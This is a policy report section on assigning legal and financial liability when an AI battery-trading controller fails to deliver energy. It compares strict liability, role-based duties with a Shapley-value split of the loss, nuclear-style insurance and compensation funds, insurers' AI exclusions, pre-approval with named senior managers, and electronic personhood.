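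No strict liability law for AI is close to adoption in the EU. Before the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, Bertolini had suggested turning it into such a law. The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee has since decided not to sue over the withdrawal, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* reports.

In the United States, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supports holding AI developers financially responsible under existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents settle whether the developer or the user should pay. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want both developers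 and operators of AI agents to be liable for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Their proposal would not help a factory that lost power because of a bad trade.

### Dividing responsibility by role

Hnatushenko and colleagues, who wrote about AI-controlled drilling, would divide liability according to each company's job. Besides the vendor and the company that runs the drilling rig, they include the *integrator*, which connects the AI to the equipment and its sensors. For a battery, the asset owner takes the place of the drilling company:

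| Company | Duties in the drilling proposal | Equivalent for the battery |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling company | Safe limits, emergency stop, fallback plan | A cap on undelivered energy, and a stop button that makes the battery deliver |
| Vendor | Representative training data, thorough simulation, stable behaviour when sensor readings are slightly off | Training and tests that include past shortages |
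| Integrator | Reliable sensors, clear handover between people and AI | A correct reading of the stored energy |

The proposal also includes a starting presumption about who is liable. Each system would have an *operational design domain*, a documented set of conditions for which it has been certified. If the AI causes harm inside that domain, the court would presume that the vendor or the integrator is liable. If it causes harm outside the domain, the court would presume that the drilling company is liable, because it should have intervened or left the AI switched off. Each company could try to prove otherwise.

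This gives every company a reason to do its own job well, but also gives the vendor a reason to define the domain narrowly. If a vendor certified its controller only for "normal market conditions", the owner would bear the loss from every shortage. The certification body that Hnatushenko and colleagues want, modelled on the one for aircraft software, could reject such a definition.

The proposal has more trouble with a failure that has two causes. Suppose the battery has sold 80 MWh and holds 100 MWh, but a faulty sensor reports only 70. A well-trained controller would deliver the 70 MWh it seems to have. This one has never met such a shortfall in training and delivers nothing. Replaying the hour with and without each fault might give:

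| Sensor | Controller | Energy not delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Well trained | 0 MWh |
| Faulty | Well trained | 10 MWh |
| Working | Poorly trained | 0 MWh |
| Faulty | Poorly trained | 80 MWh |

A working sensor would have prevented the whole 80 MWh shortfall, and better training would have prevented 70 MWh of it. These amounts add up to 150 MWh, which is more than the shortfall, so nobody can simply charge each company for what its own fault caused.

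The division of duties doesn't settle the matter either. The integrator should have caught the bad reading. The vendor should have made the controller stable when readings are slightly off, but it can argue that a 30 MWh error is not slight. It can also argue that a broken sensor lies outside the certified domain, which would move the presumption to the owner, who saw the same wrong number. Hnatushenko and colleagues offer no rule for splitting such a loss.

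Game theory has one, called the *Shapley value*. It adds the faults one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each fault adds:

- sensor: (10 + 80) ÷ 2 = 45 MWh
- controller: (70 + 0) ÷ 2 = 35 MWh

The integrator would pay €27,000 of the €48,000 imbalance charge, and the vendor would pay €21,000. The formula measures how much each fault contributed, not how careless each company was. If the integrator had checked the sensor the day before and the vendor had skipped its tests, the vendor should arguably pay more. But companies could agree on the formula in advance and avoid a long dispute.

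The factory should not have to wait for any of this. Dividing responsibility by role works better for deciding what the companies owe each other after one of them has paid the victim. The strict liability proposal needs such a division anyway, because it lets the company that paid recover money from the others.

### What nuclear law does with large losses

Nuclear law combines strict liability with insurance. Under international conventions from the 1960s, only the company operating a nuclear plant is liable for an accident, however careful it was. Lawyers call this *channelling*. Victims don't have to find out whether the reactor's designer or a supplier made the mistake. In return, many countries cap what the operator owes. The operator must also carry insurance or other financial security.

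The United States reaches a similar result through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires insurance that pays no matter which company is liable. Each large plant carries US$500 million of cover. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, which brings the total to about US$16 billion. After the Three Mile Island accident, the insurers paid about US$71 million in compensation and legal costs. Much larger accidents can exceed the available cover. The Fukushima plant in Japan had ¥120 billion of cover in 2011, but compensation has since exceeded ¥10 trillion, and the state has financed most of it.

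Channelling all claims to the operator, as nuclear liability law does, could suit a grid operator's AI, which might cause one enormous loss from a known source. It would suit batteries less well. Relieving nuclear suppliers of liability is less dangerous because regulators inspect them closely. No one inspects battery software vendors in the same way, and one faulty update could affect fifty owners at once. If the law channelled all claims to the owners, they would need a firm right to recover the money from the vendor.

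A *compensation fund* could avoid the need to prove which battery caused the outage. Suppose that several companies together fail to deliver 200 MWh, and the customers who lose power lose €1 million. The fund pays the customers, then charges the companies €5,000 for each missing MWh. The owner of a battery that failed to deliver 80 MWh owes €400,000. Nobody has to work out which battery caused which customer to lose power, or whether software or a person made the decision.

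Such a levy would strongly discourage companies from withholding energy. It would also charge a wind farm for an honest forecasting error, and could bankrupt a small one. A fund would therefore need to cap each company's contribution and spread the rest across all market participants, but this would weaken each company's incentive to prevent shortages.

### Insurers are limiting their exposure to AI

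Hnatushenko and colleagues want to require vendors of drilling AI to carry insurance, with premiums that depend on how varied the training data is and how often someone audits the system. Compulsory insurance works only if insurers will sell it at a price that reflects the risk, and the researchers say insurers can't yet price autonomous drilling because there are no legal precedents or standards.

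In January 2026, three optional exclusions for generative AI became available to American insurers. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that they apply to injury and property damage, among other harms, in general and product liability policies. They define generative AI as a trained system that can "create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A language-model agent clearly fits this definition, but a controller that only sets a charging rate probably doesn't. An insurer could still argue that the controller's commands are responses.

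The insurer Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" exclusion for any use of AI, meant for policies covering professional errors and directors' liability. It would apply to every kind of battery controller. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers also asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from general liability policies, and the regulators approved more than 80% of the requests (PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*).

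Insurers that are permitted to exclude AI risk don't necessarily do so. In July 2026, specialists interviewed by Insurance Journal did not know how many insurers had adopted the new wording, and one expected some insurers to charge more for AI risk instead of excluding it. In September, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI (Rosanes (2026), *Most carriers are silent on AI*). By November, Lucas (2026) described exclusions as spreading and most customers as unaware of them (*Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

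Even a company with several policies may find that none of them pays. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* explains that insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, which leaves gaps between them. It suggests that companies could fill these gaps with a *captive*, an insurance company they own. Product liability insurance also does not cover purely financial losses from AI, according to the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, so a vendor's policy would not pay the factory for production that never started.

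Many companies don't want to buy AI cover yet. They recognise the risk, but it may take real losses to persuade them, according to an insurance executive interviewed in *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* (Snape, 2026). This reluctance supports making insurance compulsory, at least for companies too small to pay for the harm they could cause. But insurers must also understand what they cover. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* notes that some insurers guaranteed mortgage products they could not assess before the 2008 financial crisis, and so helped to spread the losses. It recommends that insurers encourage good risk management instead of excluding AI altogether. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures to help build a strong American market for AI insurance.

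### Approval in advance, with named managers

As an alternative to compensation after harm, a regulator could require a company to get approval for its controller's operating envelope, and for a plan for how the model may change, before the controller starts trading.

Medicine offers a model for the second part. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a medical device together with a plan for updating its software. The plan lists the intended changes, the tests for each, and the risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The AI Act's exemption for planned changes works similarly, but only for high-risk systems.

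British financial regulation offers a model for naming the people responsible. Since 2016, banks have had to assign their main areas of business to senior managers whom the regulators approve. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, a regulator can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The rules have also required firms to certify that the people who approve trading algorithms, or important changes to them, are fit for the job.

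A 2018 case that did not involve AI shows how this works with a supplier's software. The bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023, a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the supplier was ready to run the system. Under such a rule, a manager at a battery owner who accepted a vendor's assurances without checking them could also be personally fined.

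For the battery, the approval might look like this:

| Decision | Who answers for it | What that person must be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Objective function and penalty weights | Owner's head of trading | Why the value given to lost supply is reasonable |
| Operating envelope | Owner's head of operations | How the limits would have worked in past shortages |
| Retraining plan | Vendor's head of engineering | That each new version passed the agreed tests |
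| Decision to use the AI at all | A member of the owner's board | That the other three had enough authority, time and money |

A head of operations can fairly be held accountable for the lack of a cap on undelivered energy, though nobody can fairly be blamed for one bid among thousands that they never saw. Holding managers responsible for such decisions also meets Matthias's condition that responsibility requires control, because they have time to think when they make them. This approach suits adaptive controllers better than a single approval at launch, as long as the tests cover every new version.

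One weakness of this approach is that fining a manager does not compensate the factory. A company could also name a junior employee to take the blame, so the regulator should accept only people with the power to switch the controller off. Once a regulator has approved an envelope, the company will cite that approval when something goes wrong. The regulator could reduce this problem by approving the tests and the named managers, while leaving the company responsible for the envelope's limits.

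Approving every battery separately would be expensive. A regulator could approve one standard envelope for each vendor's product, but then a mistake in the envelope would affect every customer. It is also unclear how much personal accountability changes behaviour. British regulators have rarely punished senior managers under these rules, and in 2025 the government proposed loosening them to reduce costs.

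### Legal personhood for AI

In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most advanced autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. The main argument for this is that a victim could claim from the AI's own fund without finding out which company was at fault. The main objection is that the fund would contain only what people had put into it, so a company could limit its losses by making the AI liable instead. An owner can already get similar protection by putting a battery in a separate company with few assets. Compulsory insurance would give victims a source of money without creating a new kind of legal person.
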